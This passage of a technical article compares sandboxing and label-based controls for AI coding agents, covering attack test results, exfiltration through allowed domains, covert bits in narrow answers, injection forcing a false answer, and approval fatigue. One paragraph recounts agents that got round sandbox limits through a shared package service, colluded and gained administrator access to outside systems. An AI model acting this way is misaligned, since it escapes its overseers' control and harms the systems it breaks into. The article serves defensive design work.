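| System and operation | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Sandlock, starting a command | About 5 milliseconds more than without a sandbox; Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock overall |
| Sandlock, running the Redis database | No measurable loss of throughput |
| Sandlock, one short network exchange with supervised sends | 55 microseconds, compared with 20 without a sandbox |
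| Aegis OS, copying a project of 1,000 files and 78 MB | 6.3 milliseconds on macOS, 15.6 to 35.1 on Linux |
| Aegis OS, starting a command on macOS | About 6.7 milliseconds |

A single model call usually takes half a second or more, so speed is a weak argument against giving each command its own sandbox.

Zhao ran 80 attacks against Aegis OS, all designed to succeed without a sandbox, and none succeeded. He also re-created the simpler design of current command-line sandboxes, which let agents edit the real project directly. That design let through 68 attacks with the network on and 48 with it off, though these figures don't measure Claude Code or Codex themselves. The 20 attacks stopped by turning off the network are more relevant here, because they were all the attacks that tried to send data over it. Most of the other 48 damaged or overwrote files. Zhao also reports that an early Linux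 version seemed to block two groups of attacks only because a configuration error had hidden the project from the sandbox. A security test should therefore also check that permitted work succeeds.

Claude Code's sandbox, as Anthropic documented it in October 2026, is off by default. Once a user turns it on, shell commands can write only to the working folder and a few others, and they reach the network through a proxy whose list of allowed domains starts out empty. But by default they can read almost the entire computer, so under the join rule their outputs would be secret whenever `customers.csv` was anywhere readable on the disk. Administrators can restrict these reads. Claude Code's file tools and hooks run outside the sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it, though administrators can make this a fatal error instead.

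In June 2026, Codex's local sandbox had the network off by default and limited writes to the active workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The cloud version runs each task in two phases. The setup phase has network access and the configured secrets so that it can install packages. Codex then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the user enables internet access. This protects the secrets from the agent, but a malicious package could still misuse them during setup.

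NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* argues for enforcing such limits in the operating system instead of the harness. NVIDIA also recommends a virtual machine with its own kernel, because a flaw in a shared kernel could let code escape. It advises destroying sandboxes regularly so that old secrets and code don't accumulate. Labels are another reason to destroy them, since a reused compartment has to keep the label of everything it has ever held.

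### Forbidden data at an allowed destination

Some jobs need the network. If the harness lets a compartment reach a site, anyone who can read data there could receive anything the compartment holds. With sets of permitted readers as labels, the condition for a safe destination is:

readers at the destination ⊆ readers permitted for every input

A company's private code repository can meet this condition for the company's source code, but `github.com` as a whole can't, because anyone with an account can publish a page there. Anthropic warns that allowing broad domains like `github.com` can leak data. Claude Code's proxy also relies on the hostname a program supplies and doesn't decrypt traffic by default, so a program may be able to give an allowed hostname but connect to a different site.

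Aegis OS applies narrower rules. In Zhao's tests, an agent with a GitHub key for one project couldn't use the key to publish a public note, even when the agent disguised the path. But an agent allowed to create issues in that project can paste source code into one. Aegis OS scans up to 64 kilobytes of a request body for keys in known formats, and Zhao acknowledges that ordinary source code or encoded text can get past the scan.

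Services that seem only to deliver data to a sandbox can also carry data out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts an incident, involving no outside attacker, that occurred during OpenAI's internal training and evaluation with some model safeguards disabled. The agents ran in separate sandboxes that restricted direct connections, but they could reach a shared software package service that would make other connections on their behalf. They used it to communicate with each other and to send requests to the wider internet. They went on to compromise systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

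The model provider also receives data. Anthropic notes that isolation doesn't change what Claude Code sends to the model, so text that a script prints can leave the computer even when the script has no network access.

### Child branches with a fixed exit

Printed text also makes the label of the agent's own context more restrictive. APPA avoids this by letting the agent read restricted material in a disposable child branch:

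1. The parent fixes the format of the answer before the child reads anything new.
2. The child starts with a copy of the parent's conversation and the parent's label. If it started with an unrestricted label, an agent could use a branch to launder secrets it had already read.
3. The child reads the web page or file. Only the child's label becomes more restrictive.
4. The child returns an answer in the fixed format, and APPA discards the rest of its conversation.

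The format can include yes-or-no values, numbers within set limits, choices from a fixed list and short lists of these. It can't include free text. If the answer is v, the parent's new label is

label(parent) ⊔ label(v)

Kravchenko and colleagues stress that fitting the format doesn't make v public or trusted. Someone has to write a rule that gives v a less restrictive label, and that rule becomes part of the trusted computing base. The child can also return free text with its full label. If that label would restrict the parent further, the parent has to accept it explicitly. If the agent abandons the child, the parent's label stays the same.

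Abandoning a branch doesn't undo its actions. An email the child sent remains sent, and APPA records it in a log shared by all branches, so an agent can't use a new branch to evade a rule against sending something twice. A branch isolates only the conversation, so any script the child runs still needs a sandbox.

### How much an answer can carry

If an exit allows k different answers, one answer can carry at most log₂ k bits, and n answers can carry n × log₂ k. For text made from the 95 printable characters of basic English keyboards, the limits are:

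| Exit | Possible answers | Bits per answer | Answers needed to leak a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 128 |
| One of 16 values | 16 | 4 | 32 |
| A 200-character string | 95²⁰⁰ | About 1,314 | 1 |

Each choice among 16 layouts can reveal one hexadecimal digit of a key, while a 200-character summary can hold ten whole keys.

Errors also leak information. If a script can return yes, return no or crash, and the outcome is public, each run can leak up to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. An attacker then needs only 81 runs to extract the 128-bit key, instead of 128. Differences in timing can leak more.

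A harness can limit repeated queries by counting each answer against a budget for the secret. The budget has to cover all sessions and branches, or an agent could get a new budget by starting a new branch. The right size depends on the secret. Eleven yes-or-no answers reveal very little about a random 128-bit key, but they are enough to find the exact number of customers if it is at most 2,047. One answer is enough to reveal whether a particular person is a customer.

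### A well-formed answer can be false

Suppose an agent receives an invoice by email and asks a child branch whether it is genuine. The exit allows only yes or no. An injection in the invoice makes the child answer yes, so the parent pays the attacker. Restricting the answer to one correctly formatted bit doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker only needs to control that bit.

For integrity, a narrow exit limits the attacker to the listed answers but doesn't ensure that the chosen answer is correct. That limit is enough when every listed answer is safe. For example, if the partner's page can only select one of 16 layouts that the company has already approved, the worst result is a report with a poorly chosen layout. But if one of the answers authorises a payment, the system needs evidence from a source the attacker doesn't control, or a person has to endorse the answer.

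The same problem affects secret compartments. Suppose the company allows a script to release one number, the customer count. A script written under an attacker's influence could instead return four digits of someone's phone number, and the exit would accept them because the number's format doesn't show how the script calculated it.

### Approval, redaction and declassification

A safer rule for the customer count specifies the calculation as well as the format. The company could review a short program that counts the rows, and let only that program release a number. The model's script could then use the published count but couldn't replace it. This works for results the company expects to publish repeatedly, but less well for unanticipated ones.

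Redaction removes or replaces sensitive parts of an output. In APPA, a registered sanitizer can do this under a rule that specifies which labels it may change. A redactor could remove customer names from the copying version's report, but it would leave in the branching version's "Priority: high" line.

A human reviewer has the same difficulty with that line. The protection an approval gives also depends on what it covers. In APPA, an approval covers one exact call, works once and leaves all labels unchanged, so the model can't switch the recipient afterwards or reuse the approval for a second message. Claude Code's approval for a new domain is broader, since a plain "yes" allows the site for the rest of the session. NVIDIA advises against saving approvals for actions that would break isolation, because an attacker can exploit permission the user gave for a legitimate purpose.

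Asking every time has its own cost. Zhao applied four sets of rules to logs of 52 real coding sessions, with 28,087 tool calls in total:

| Rule | Approval requests | Average per session |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before every change | 14,974 | 288 |
| Approve edits and listed commands automatically | 8,016 | 154 |
| Use a sandbox and ask at each merge | 1,397 | 27 |
| Aegis OS with limited standing approvals | 315 | 6 |

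Lists of safe commands helped less than one might expect, partly because 39% of shell commands chained several commands or contained a short program. The sandbox made the largest difference. The last reduction, from 27 requests to six, relies on approvals that stay valid for a time, which is close to what NVIDIA warns against. The logs come from a single organisation, and Zhao counted requests but did not test whether people judged them better when there were fewer.

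Direct evidence on approval fatigue comes from older settings. Zhao cites studies of phone permissions and browser warnings in which people often ignored or misunderstood the prompts, and the design and frequency of prompts affected whether people heeded them. Developers who face 288 requests in a session may well behave similarly, but these studies don't show how often they would approve a harmful command.

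Codex can send approval requests to a second model instead of the user. OpenAI uses this feature internally, along with a network policy that allows expected destinations and blocks unwanted ones. If the review fails or times out, Codex doesn't carry out the action. This leaves users with fewer requests to review, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that a model makes an unpredictable reference monitor, since attackers can write inputs that exploit gaps in its reasoning. The review can block some improper releases of secret data, but it can't guarantee that it will block them all.

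### Tasks that need private data, untrusted text and the network

Compartments try to separate private data, untrusted content and external communication, a combination Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta. The main objection to compartments is that real coding work often combines all three, and Wang and Zheng concede that a legitimate step often needs them all. For example, a developer might ask an agent to read a stranger's bug report, fix the company's private code and upload the fix.

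That task can be split into compartments. The company's private repository may receive the company's code, so uploading the fix there doesn't break Policy 1. Trusted code can upload it to a fixed address, which satisfies Policy 2. The agent can install packages in an earlier phase that has no private files, and a proxy can hold the repository's password. The compartment with the private code and the bug report then needs no network access. The fix is still untrusted, so someone has to review it before it runs with wider access.

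Other tasks are hard to split this way. To find out why an outside payment service rejects certain customers' records, an agent might have to send requests, read the replies and follow documentation as it finds it. Artificial records may not reproduce the fault. If the payment service is already entitled to the records, the company can let the agent connect only to that service. Otherwise, a person has to approve each disclosure.

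Nobody has published a measurement of how many coding tasks fall into each group. Wang and Zheng ran Python, Node, `make` and the test tool `pytest` unmodified under Sandlock after granting access to temporary folders, but they leave a systematic compatibility study to future work. Some common tools still don't run in a sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox can't run `docker`, for example, and Anthropic's documented workaround is to run `docker` commands outside it, with the user's full access.
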